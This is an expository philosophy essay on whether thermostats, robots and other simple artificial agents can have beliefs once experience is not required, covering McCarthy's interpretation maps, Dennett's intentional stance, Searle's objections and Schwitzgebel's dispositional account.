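# Whether simple artificial agents can have beliefs if belief does not require experience

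## What belief is, and what remains when experience is not required

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is a state of taking something to be the case. The term is broader than in everyday English, where "I believe so" often signals doubt. A person who takes it that a mug is on the desk believes it, even if she has never stopped to consider the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives this as the general usage among English-speaking philosophers. In *Belief* (2025), an article in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, Mandelbaum and Ballarini define the word in nearly the same way, as the attitude of regarding something as true.

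Neither definition mentions consciousness. Many theories of belief nonetheless include an experiential requirement, the claim that nothing can believe unless it has, or could have, conscious experiences of some kind. Simple agents are artificial systems that sense, change state and act, but have few states and a narrow range of tasks. If simple agents such as thermostats and small robots experience nothing, as is usually assumed, the requirement implies that they have no beliefs. Without the requirement, the question is open, and the answer depends on what else belief involves.

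### Propositions, beliefs and desires

People believe propositions, such as that the room is cold. A proposition is, roughly, what a sentence expresses. The English sentence "snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Belief is one of several attitudes a subject can have to a proposition; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists desire, hope, intention and doubt. Two people can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one believes that the room is cold and the other merely hopes so.

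Desire is the attitude that most needs to be distinguished from belief, because the two produce action together. Philosophers usually distinguish them by direction of fit: a belief ought to match the world, whereas the world may or may not come to match a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes beliefs as true or false and desires as satisfied or unsatisfied. Someone who believes that a warm room is cold has made a mistake. Someone who wants a cold room to be warm hasn't made that kind of mistake, even though her desire is unsatisfied.

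The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief as dispositions to act, where a disposition is a tendency to act or react in a certain way in certain circumstances, other things being equal. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. These definitions do not mention experience, but Stalnaker meant them for "a potentially rational agent", and it is not at all clear that a thermostat is one.

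### Experience, and four ways of requiring it

"Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) uses the standard examples of feeling pain, feeling dizzy and seeing a colour. Detecting something and reacting to it seems different, since we can accept that a smoke alarm detects smoke without supposing that there is anything it is like to be a smoke alarm. The concept of experience also differs from that of intentionality, the philosophers' word for the "aboutness" of mental states, such as a thought's being about snow.

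The experiential requirement comes in at least four forms.

- A believer must be disposed to feel certain things. Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of a person who believes that there is beer in the fridge and who is apt, among much else, to feel surprise on opening the door and finding none.
- A belief must be accessible to consciousness. John Searle (2011), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, an article that dates from 1990, argues that any unconscious state that is really about something must be one that could in principle become conscious.
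- A belief is a feeling of conviction. According to Declan Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced of it.
- Experience is the source of what thoughts are about. On the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes, some states are about things simply through what it is like to be in them, and all other states owe their aboutness at least partly to these.

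These claims differ in strength. Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of tendencies to act, to feel and to draw conclusions, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. A person who felt no surprise on finding the fridge empty could still have believed that there was beer in it. His version therefore doesn't flatly rule out belief in a being with no experiences at all, but it makes such a being at best a borderline case. Searle's version is stricter in principle, since it requires every such state to be, in Kriegel's gloss, "at least potentially conscious". It is lenient in practice, because a state can meet that requirement and still remain unconscious for a lifetime.

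The strongest version of the theory that experience is the source of aboutness holds that every state with aboutness consists of experience, and it has few defenders. Most proponents accept a weaker version, on which other states can be about things too, provided that experience helps to explain how. That experience need not belong to the subject whose states are in question. On one account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Uriah Kriegel, states without experience get their aboutness from how an ideal rational interpreter would read them, and the relevant experiences are the interpreter's. This account leaves open whether a robot without experiences has beliefs. On the other accounts in this family, a state is about something because of its links to the subject's own experiences, so the states of a robot without experiences would not be about anything.

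### Why drop the requirement

People attribute beliefs to others largely to explain and predict what they do. A neighbour takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain, believes that an umbrella will keep her dry, and doesn't want to get wet. This explanation doesn't include how any of this feels to her. Smithies, who wants to keep experience in the definition of belief, grants that explaining and predicting behaviour is a familiar answer to why people attribute beliefs. If that were the concept's whole purpose, a state that explained and predicted behaviour in this way would have a good claim to be a belief, whether or not it involved any feeling.

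Predicting conduct is probably not the only purpose of the concept of belief. Smithies points out that people also use the concept to criticise one another as irrational, and he argues that feelings of conviction are open to the same criticism. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, adds that someone who asks what a friend believes often wants to know what the friend privately thinks and feels, and not just what she will say or buy. The appeal to prediction therefore supports a concept of belief suited to predicting conduct, but does not show that people ordinarily use that concept.

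Another reason comes from beliefs that nobody is thinking about. At any moment, an adult is thinking about only a tiny part of what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind, yet he goes on believing it in between, presumably even while he is asleep. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person is thinking it and dispositional, or standing, the rest of the time. Standing beliefs are an awkward case for anyone who holds that every state with aboutness consists of experience, since it is not easy to see which experience Harry's belief could consist of while he sleeps. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, a 2023 blog post, claims that much intentionality is unconscious, so a general theory of it in terms of consciousness is a "nonstarter".

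Defenders of the requirement can reply that if someone woke Harry and showed him a plaid tie, he would feel convinced that it was hideous. Searle and Smithies both allow for beliefs of this sort. Standing beliefs show that a believer need not be experiencing anything at the time. The conclusion that a believer need never experience anything requires a further premise, that a standing belief is a belief because of how it affects action and inference, and not because of its tendency to become conscious. That premise is plausible, but the example of Harry doesn't prove it, because his belief has both features.

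Requiring experience for belief also creates a practical problem, because it may be hard to find out whether an artificial system has experiences. Schwitzgebel reports a present consensus that artificial systems are not meaningfully conscious, but he thinks it may soon end and that a long dispute is likely to follow. Some researchers will hold that consciousness depends on biology, and any proposed test will rest on assumptions about consciousness that its opponents can reasonably reject. If belief requires experience, we cannot say whether a nurse's assistant robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer until that dispute is settled, even though everyone on the ward can see which drawer it goes to. To avoid this problem, Schwitzgebel proposes the term belief*, which means belief without any commitment to experience.

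The difficulty of telling whether a machine is conscious is a good reason to want a concept of belief that leaves experience out. It gives little reason to think that the existing concept already does so, since belief could require experience even if experience is hard to detect. The difficulty is also less pressing for a thermostat than for a talking robot, because fewer people are seriously unsure whether a thermostat is conscious. For the simplest machines, the advantage of leaving experience out is instead that one can examine how the machine works before deciding whether it believes anything.

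### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for belief if nothing believes without meeting it, and sufficient if whatever meets it believes. The experiential requirement is that experience is necessary for belief. Dropping this requirement does not make the remaining conditions easy to meet. If a club that admits only town residents over eighteen drops its residence rule, a ten-year-old from the next town still cannot join.

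The same point holds for belief. Let E be the condition that a thing has, or could have, experiences, and let C be everything else that some theory demands of a believer. The original theory is then:

x is a believer if and only if x meets E and x meets C.

Removing the experiential requirement gives:

x is a believer if and only if x meets C.

Everything that counts as a believer under the first formula also counts under the second. The second formula may add no new believers, since the two pick out exactly the same things if nothing without experiences could meet C. Under the second formula, a thermostat's lack of experience no longer shows that it lacks beliefs. But nobody has yet shown that a thermostat meets C, so anyone who claims that thermostats have beliefs still needs to argue that they meet it.

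Smithies argued in earlier work that a disposition to feel convinced is necessary for belief, and in a newer paper he argues that it is sufficient. Only the necessity claim rules out belief in machines without experiences. Someone could accept that anyone disposed to feel convinced of something believes it, and still hold that there are other ways to believe it.

Accounts of belief that don't require experience vary widely in what they require instead. One example is Fred Dretske's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, which he applied to certain marine bacteria. These bacteria contain internal magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north tends downward, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims towards deep water and away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to it. On Dretske's theory, the magnets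 represent something, because their function is to indicate the direction of safe water. (A representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be used as standing for it, and can be wrong.) But he denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because he thought belief takes an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning associations and ready to guide the organism's behaviour. He considered exactly how rich the set must be to be a question about where to draw the boundary of a word, not a deep question about what exists. If he was right, some disputes over whether simple agents have beliefs are about how to use the word, and matter less than they seem to.

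Donald Davidson proposed a much stricter standard that also doesn't mention experience. He argued that a believer must have a language and must understand that beliefs can be false. By that standard dogs have no beliefs and, according to the Encyclopedia's entry, two-year-olds may have none either, which seems implausible. Davidson's conditions may well be too strong, but they show that a philosopher can drop the experience requirement and still deny that any machine simpler than a competent speaker has beliefs.

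Theories like Schwitzgebel's, which treat belief as a cluster of tendencies, do not fit the two formulas exactly because they have no fixed list of conditions from which to remove some. The same point still applies as a matter of degree. If the feelings are removed from the cluster, a machine with all the remaining tendencies is a clear case of belief*, but a machine with only two or three of them is not.

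Whether simple agents have beliefs depends almost entirely on C. Some philosophers define it by behaviour, either as a pattern of dispositions or as whatever makes it useful to describe a system as believing. Functionalists define it by a state's functional role, which consists of what typically causes the state, what the state causes, and how it combines with other states. Representationalists require a stored representation of what the system believes, in a form the system can use when it reasons or acts.

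### Five machines and two questions

Testing these definitions requires machines simple enough that nobody would suspect they have an inner life. The five below differ in how much they do and how they work internally.

- A thermostat turns the heating on when its sensor registers a temperature below a set point, and off again when the room has warmed up.
- A counting machine receives inputs of two kinds and keeps count of them.
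- A pill-fetching robot rolls to the drawer where it last left a patient's pills.
- A sentence-storing program holds sentences in a machine code, one of which might translate as "the chemical formula for water is H2O", and looks them up when it needs them to answer a question.
- A giant lookup table contains a ready-made output for every sequence of inputs that it could receive, and does nothing except find the right entry.

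One can ask whether attributing beliefs to a machine helps anyone predict what it will do, and whether the attribution is true in a sense that goes beyond being useful. Instrumentalists give different answers to these two questions even for human beings. Radical instrumentalists hold that talk of belief is useful although there are no beliefs. Moderate instrumentalists hold that beliefs are real, but only in the way that the equator is real. There is no physical line on the ground, but saying that a country lies on the equator still says something true about where it is.

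A belief attribution can also be true but almost useless. An American who never travels may believe that Nice has at least one church, and the belief may never affect what she does. Similarly, if the sentence-storing program holds a sentence about water and nobody ever asks it about water, attributing the corresponding belief does not help predict anything the program will actually do. A representationalist might still count it as a belief, provided that the program would use the sentence if asked.

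## Belief as a useful description: McCarthy's thermostat and Dennett's intentional stance

Truth and usefulness are also separate in the best-known argument that thermostats have beliefs, which comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) said it is legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when the attribution expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He called the attribution useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought attributing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

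Whether thermostats pass the test of legitimacy depends on what a belief attribution expresses about a person. Suppose a woman believes that her room is too cold. If that means only that she is in a state that cold rooms tend to cause and that leads her to turn up the heating, much the same can be true of a thermostat. Someone who thinks belief requires experience will answer that the attribution also describes what she feels or could feel. McCarthy did not try to refute this answer. He proposed to attribute mental qualities one at a time, without combining them into a concept of mind, and he declined in advance to meet objections of the form "unless it also does X". He also explained awareness as belief in certain sentences, which makes belief the more basic of the two.

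### Why attribute beliefs to a program whose listing we have

McCarthy tested his proposal on a case that looks unfavourable to it, a computer program whose complete listing we have. The listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and anyone can find out by simulating the program and its surroundings, without using the concept of belief. McCarthy still gave six reasons for attributing beliefs to the program.

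- We may know the program but not its state at this moment, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what we can find out about that state.
- A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or we may not know enough about the environment to set one up.
- Attributing beliefs may let us derive general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.
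- The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief and only then look for the piece of code responsible.
- The difference between this program and another may be easiest to express as a difference in what the two believe.

McCarthy granted that all six reasons are epistemological, meaning they concern limits on what we can find out and use. He compared beliefs to the higher levels at which engineers describe a computer. Someone who writes a compiler works with the machine's instructions and can ignore its transistors. But he noted that the instructions fully determine what happens at their own level, whereas a description in terms of beliefs and goals never predicts everything.

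If we talk about beliefs only because of our own limits, a cleverer observer might not need to. McCarthy's most interesting response is a thought experiment about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. Mathematicians have shown that patterns of these cells can work as computers, so McCarthy imagined robots made of them, who know the complete physics of their world and its initial state. Even they could not calculate what the other robots were about to do. A simulation inside the grid runs more slowly than the grid itself, and no shortcut can work for every pattern, because a robot that could predict its own next action in time could then do something else. McCarthy claimed that a successful robot would have to attribute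 beliefs and purposes to the others, though he admitted he had no idea how to prove it. If he was right, any agent that has to predict other agents from within the same world, human or not, needs to talk about beliefs. But this argument applies only to agents about as complicated as the predictor, so it does not cover thermostats.

### How to judge a scheme of attribution

McCarthy wanted a definition precise enough to be used to criticise particular attributions of belief. He wrote B(s,p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. B is an interpretation map, a function that assigns to each inner state the beliefs an observer reads into it. The observer chooses the language of the sentences. The definition does not require the machine to store any sentences, so one can use English to describe the beliefs of a dog or a corporation.

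If we know the structure of a particular machine, we can write down a map for it. McCarthy thought no single formula could do this for every machine in every world, so he asked what makes a map good. His second-order definition, β(W,M,B), means that B is a good interpretation map for machine M in world W. A map is good if the beliefs it attributes agree with our ideas of what M would believe, and those beliefs may well be false. McCarthy offered seven criteria for a good map.

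- The beliefs attributed in a state should include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another.
- They should change in a reasonable way, by inference, observation or communication, and not too fast.
- They should be as consistent as possible, although we sometimes have to attribute inconsistent beliefs to people and machines.
- Together with the machine's goals, they should make its behaviour look fairly rational, in that it does what it believes will achieve those goals.
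- If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also attribute to it a goal that involves lying.
- Sometimes the map should include introspective beliefs, such as the belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
- A map that attributes fewer beliefs, and fewer changes of belief, is better if it accounts for the same behaviour and the same inner changes.

These criteria apply to a whole map. For a single belief, McCarthy proposed that a machine believes p in state s if every reasonably good map attributes p to it in that state. He expected good maps to agree, and compared finding one to breaking a cipher. Codebreakers can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but they almost never find two quite different solutions unless the message is very short.

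McCarthy's definition ties beliefs to inner states, so it is not behaviourist, even though its criteria refer to behaviour. He wanted changes in those states to correspond to changes in belief as far as possible. He objected to defining mental states by behaviour alone because one mental state can stop another from showing. For example, a person may think someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

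### The thermostat, state by state

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the set point and off when it is a degree above. Within the two-degree band between, it leaves the heat as it is. With a set point of 20 degrees, the simplest interpretation map is this:

| Temperature | Attributed belief | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or below | The room is too cold | Tells the furnace to turn on |
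| Between 19 and 21 degrees | The room is OK | Nothing |
| 21 degrees or above | The room is too hot | Tells the furnace to turn off |

McCarthy added one goal, that the room should be OK. He attributed no other beliefs to the thermostat, not even about whether the heat is on, and none about the weather or the battle of Waterloo. Leaving out the heat makes sense because, at 20 degrees, it is still on if the room is warming up and off if the room is cooling down. The map assigns the same belief in both cases, so we cannot infer from that belief whether the heat is on.

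The map does well on consistency because it never attributes two of the three beliefs at once. The beliefs also change for a good reason, since they come from observing the temperature. Introspection can't be assessed, because the thermostat doesn't believe that it believes anything. The thermostat communicates only by issuing commands, which McCarthy left out of his discussion.

The remaining criteria are harder to meet than McCarthy acknowledged. "The room is too cold" obviously implies "the room is not too hot", but the map doesn't include the second belief, and McCarthy remarks that the thermostat does no reasoning. Adding the belief would satisfy the first criterion but make the map less economical. Economy might even count against "the room is OK", since a map that attributed no belief inside the band would account for the same commands. McCarthy observed that the beliefs lead to action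 in accordance with the goal, but his criterion for rational action is stricter. It requires the machine to do what it believes will achieve the goal, and none of the three beliefs is about what turning on the furnace would achieve.

McCarthy knew that his map was not the only possible one. A second map would give the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He was not sure which map was better, but preferred the second for anyone interested in errors of the thermometer. He also conceded that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept of being too cold. The phrase "too cold" belongs to our language, and we can't infer the thermostat's structure from the structure of the phrase. This is not a problem on his account, because the map only has to link states to sentences. A philosopher who thinks that believing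 something requires grasping the concepts in it will say that the concession defeats his account.

McCarthy acknowledged that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and said he insisted on doing so "partly as a provocation". He claimed only a modest intellectual benefit, which is that the same three beliefs and goal describe thermostats that measure and represent temperature by different mechanisms.

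Complexity does not determine whether something has beliefs either. McCarthy found it hard to attribute beliefs or goals to cars, though they are much more complex than thermostats, and he thought the same might be true of a computer's hardware without its program. He did not explain why, but a likely reason is that a car of the 1970s went where its driver steered it, so the driver's beliefs already explained where it went. Under the economy criterion, the best map assigns no beliefs to a stone that doesn't change or do anything, because there is nothing for beliefs to explain.

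### Faults and false beliefs

The practical case for McCarthy's proposal depends on whether belief talk helps people find out what has gone wrong with a machine. His main example was his own heating system. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to the two floors, and a third controlled the furnace to keep the water at the right temperature. When it became too hot upstairs, the household considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A plumber found that the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

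The story gives mixed support for attributing beliefs. The two hypotheses about false beliefs helped people decide where to look, but both were wrong. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which can be described without any mental words. McCarthy makes a better point about what the system lacked. He saw no reason to attribute to it the knowledge that it had failed to shut off the water, and without that knowledge it could neither report the failure nor work around it. The household worked around it by turning everything off until the house had cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. The heating system was physically capable of doing the same, so saying that it lacked the knowledge is a compact way to specify what a better system would need.

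McCarthy also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. It no longer controls anything, but he still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it this way would help someone fix it. So on his view, a thermostat's belief does not consist simply in its effect on the furnace.

Describing a machine in terms of beliefs is more useful in McCarthy's example of a time-sharing system, a program that shares one computer among many users. Such systems often ran for years, and the people who repaired them often hadn't written them. Suppose the system won't run a user's program. It may believe that the user doesn't want to run anything, that he has just had a turn, that he has used up his quota, or that his program needs something that is unavailable. According to McCarthy, one can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding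 of how the system works inside. The case is imaginary, and he reported no actual repairs, but it is more persuasive than the valve because most of the people involved have no other way to describe the fault. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) allowed that the system's programmer might be able to translate statements about its beliefs into statements about the computer's memory, but an ordinary user usually cannot, even if he is a programmer by profession.

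### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already argued for similar views in 1971, starting from how people predict things. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of doing so. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended. This is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, that assumption fails and only the physical stance can still predict what the clock will do.

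Someone taking the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett's working rule is to attribute to the system belief in all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. A thermostat's only interest is the temperature, and its only experience comes from one sensor, so the rule gives much the same short list of beliefs as McCarthy's.

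Dennett starts by assuming that a system is perfectly rational and believes everything its beliefs imply, then weakens that assumption as needed. Jago objects in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that this attributes far too much to limited reasoners. A mathematics student who knows the axioms of a theory would count as believing every theorem, and Jago finds no satisfactory method for removing the excess beliefs. McCarthy prefers to attribute the fewest beliefs needed, so his method avoids starting with too many and is better suited to very simple machines.

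McCarthy thought Dennett had been too generous to chess programs. He held that the programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and that this explained many of their weaknesses. He also distinguished using a law of logic from believing it, since a program can draw inferences by a rule without being able to represent that rule. He and Dennett agreed that such programs had some beliefs but disagreed about how much to attribute to them.

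Dennett went further than McCarthy, claiming that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict from the intentional stance. Such a system believes p if and only if the most predictive interpretation of it includes p among its beliefs. A thermostat appears to qualify, since one can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Dennett thought this way of predicting behaviour also works to some extent for clams, apple trees that blossom too early, and even lightning.

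Dennett saw a danger that the intentional stance would work on everything. One could describe the lectern in a lecture room as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, and its staying put would fit that description. Dennett answers that the description gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit. McCarthy has a similar reason for not ascribing beliefs to stones. However, Dennett's answer also casts doubt on whether the thermostat has beliefs, because an engineer can predict its behaviour perfectly well without mentioning them.

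Dennett agreed that it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one person's point of view but not from a cleverer person's. He replied that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they failed to see that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. "Real Patterns", a later paper, defends the reality of such patterns. Dennett's reply is much weaker for the thermostat than for the stockbroker. Thermostats of different construction do share a pattern, as McCarthy noted, but an engineer can describe it from the design stance as switching on below one temperature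 and off above another, and it isn't clear what she misses by leaving out belief.

### What a thermostat's beliefs are about

Dennett called the thermostat about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, including some missing from McCarthy's account, such as that the boiler is on and that turning on the boiler is the way to warm the room. But Dennett argued that this credits the thermostat with too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. He suggested replacing the words with letters, so that the thermostat believes that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

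The letters matter because their meanings depend on how the mechanism is installed. When it is connected to a temperature sensor and a boiler, it regulates the warmth of a room. Without any internal change, it could regulate the water in a tank if connected to a float and an inlet valve, or the speed of a train if given other attachments. If its state is about a particular boiler, that is only because someone connected it to that boiler.

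Dennett then described how to give the thermostat's beliefs a more definite subject. He imagined adding an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering occupants, and an ear so that people can tell the thermostat how cold it is. Some facts about geography would let it conclude that the room is probably cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gave it more tasks, such as choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition gives its belief-like states more ways to arise and more effects on what it does, and makes the mechanism harder to transfer to a tank or a train. If the enriched thermostat were moved to a new environment, it would register the difference and change its state. Eventually only one interpretation of its states would work in practice, though others could always be possible in principle. Dennett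 concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat starts to really represent the world, and that our beliefs differ from its beliefs in degree.

His argument raises a problem for McCarthy. On McCarthy's definition, a machine believes p only if every reasonably good map attributes p to it. If a map about water tanks were as good as a map about rooms, no belief about rooms would appear on both, and the thermostat would not believe that the room is too cold. It would be like a cipher too short to have a single solution. McCarthy can answer that his criteria apply to a map for a machine in a particular world. In a world where the sensor hangs on a living-room wall, the map about water tanks attributes beliefs that do not come from observation. This answer works, but it relies on the same fact about the installation that Dennett relied on, and it doesn't settle whether the thermostat's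 belief is about the room or only about the air next to the sensor.

### Searle's objection and the replies to it

McCarthy's thermostat became famous partly because John Searle made fun of it. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage from one of Searle's books in which he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: the room is too hot, the room is too cold, and the room is just right.

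Searle (1980) also objected to McCarthy's view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, as part of his case against strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He accepted that people say a door knows when to open or a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He thought they use these metaphors because tools extend human purposes, and that the metaphors prove nothing. But he rejected McCarthy's claim if it meant that thermostats literally have beliefs. Searle argued that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He also thought a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which a theory that attributes beliefs to most machines cannot do.

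Searle admitted asserting his starting fact without argument, but he challenged the reader to think for one minute about what it would take for the "hunk of metal" on the wall to have real beliefs. Those beliefs would need to have direction of fit, propositional content and conditions of satisfaction, and be capable of being strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. If belief doesn't require experience, some of this list loses its force, because nervousness is a feeling. The rest still counts against the thermostat. Whether a belief is superstitious depends on how the believer formed it and what would change her mind, and a thermostat can form its beliefs in only one way and can't question them.

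McCarthy replied to Searle in a draft, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He denied that he had attributed beliefs to telephones, light switches or calculators. He held that one should attribute beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge about it is best expressed by attributing beliefs that satisfy axioms like those in his earlier paper, and that thermostats sometimes qualify. A parent might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The example also answers part of Searle's challenge, since the parent attributes a false belief to the thermostat and the thermostat acts on it. But McCarthy's word "someone's" causes a problem, because the child may need an explanation in terms of thinking, while the engineer who installed the thermostat doesn't. If this difference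 decides whether the thermostat has a belief, then it has one relative to the child but not to the engineer, which is the result that Dennett called intolerable. McCarthy would have done better to say that the candle example shows the attribution is useful to some people, and to argue separately that it is legitimate.

McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would invent a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but the system is simpler with 0 and 1 in it. In the 1983 draft, he matched the thermostat with one and a stone with zero. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that any theory which grants beliefs to thermostats must be false, because a theory may classify a borderline case in a surprising way if doing so makes it simpler overall. But we need a theory of belief before we can judge whether including thermostats makes it simpler. Mathematicians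 have a theory of numbers, while McCarthy described his own paper as exploratory and left the axioms for later work.

Neither McCarthy nor Dennett has to accept that minds are everywhere. McCarthy excludes stones and probably cars, and he noted that the machines of his day rarely had beliefs about beliefs. Such a theory can still distinguish people from thermostats by how many beliefs they have, how they reason from them and how closely those beliefs are tied to the world. Searle wanted a sharp line between things that have minds and things that don't, but it is fair to ask why there has to be one. Searle's complaint is more damaging to Dennett, who admits that the intentional stance works a little even on lightning, and who thinks the task of separating real believers from things we merely treat as believers is endless.

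Searle's later writings connect understanding closely with consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that his original 1980 argument does not directly support this shift, and that people who reject the connection can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness. If they want to exclude thermostats, they still need a reason to do so.

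Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who counted himself on Dennett's side, proposed a condition for attributing beliefs that has nothing to do with experience. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, called it the unity condition: we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose that a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing to the explanation. Now suppose that another animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. Its actions may have nothing in common except that each is likely to get it food, so explaining them by beliefs and desires can meet the condition. Bennett allowed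 that the condition is a matter of degree, but he thought that some things, including thermostats, do not meet it at all.

This is a better argument than Searle's because it gives a reason to deny that the thermostat has beliefs instead of assuming it. McCarthy's observation that the same beliefs fit thermostats of many different designs does not answer it, because we can describe what those designs share without mentioning beliefs: they all respond to low temperature by calling for heat. The argument is much weaker against the enriched thermostat, which might order fuel after seeing people shiver, or check the weather stripping after hearing a complaint or learning that it is in Winnipeg in December. These episodes share no single stimulus or movement, and the simplest description that covers them all is that the thermostat took the room to be cold.

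## Belief as a pattern of dispositions: the robot that looks for moved pills

The enriched thermostat can reasonably be said to believe that the room is cold, because that belief would explain many different things it does. On Schwitzgebel's account, believing is just having a varied pattern of dispositions like this one. A thing can have a disposition without showing it. Salt in a dry jar is still soluble, because it would dissolve if someone dropped it into water.

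Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. A hot-tempered person tends to respond angrily to small provocations, to stay angry long after a quarrel, and to get frustrated quickly when she can't have her way. Something in her brain presumably explains these tendencies, but to be hot-tempered is just to have them. A creature with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as hot-tempered. Schwitzgebel calls the dispositions that people readily associate with a trait or belief its dispositional stereotype. Something can depart from the stereotype and still have the trait or belief, just as a three-legged tiger is still a tiger.

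Schwitzgebel divides the dispositions that make up a belief into behavioural (tendencies to act), phenomenal (tendencies to feel) and cognitive (tendencies to draw conclusions). A person has the belief if she matches its stereotype closely enough and in the right respects, and how close is enough depends partly on why someone is asking. He imagines a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees or warriors. Someone predicting her score in a quiz on dates can say that she believes it, but someone who wants to know how well she understands the event probably shouldn't.

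All these dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may know about the beer in his fridge and be too stingy to offer it. Schwitzgebel treats this failure as excused, so it doesn't count against the belief. If Joe denies having any beer, and he isn't lying, confused about the question or under threat, the failure is unexcused and he probably doesn't realise that the beer is there. Likewise, if a pill-fetching robot doesn't move because its battery is flat, we can't conclude anything from that about where it takes the pills to be.

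### Superficialism and the word "schmelief"

Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism about belief. A superficialist about a property thinks that whether a thing has it depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe, though superficialists can disagree about which facts those are. A behaviourist counts only what a thing does and would do, so what is inside it doesn't matter. On that version, a figure of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted exactly like a person who believes this, though presumably no piece of wood could. Schwitzgebel's own version also counts conscious experiences and cognitive dispositions, but not brain states or the low-level organisation of the mind.

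To defend this, Schwitzgebel imagines people who match us in everything they would do, feel and infer, although their minds work differently. We could reserve the word "belief" for people like ourselves and say that the others have "schmeliefs". If Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous and Jordan schmelieves it, anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them needs to know the same thing. We would therefore want a third word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". We would use it more than the other two, especially for new acquaintances whose inner workings we don't know. He concludes that lululieving is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believing" all along.

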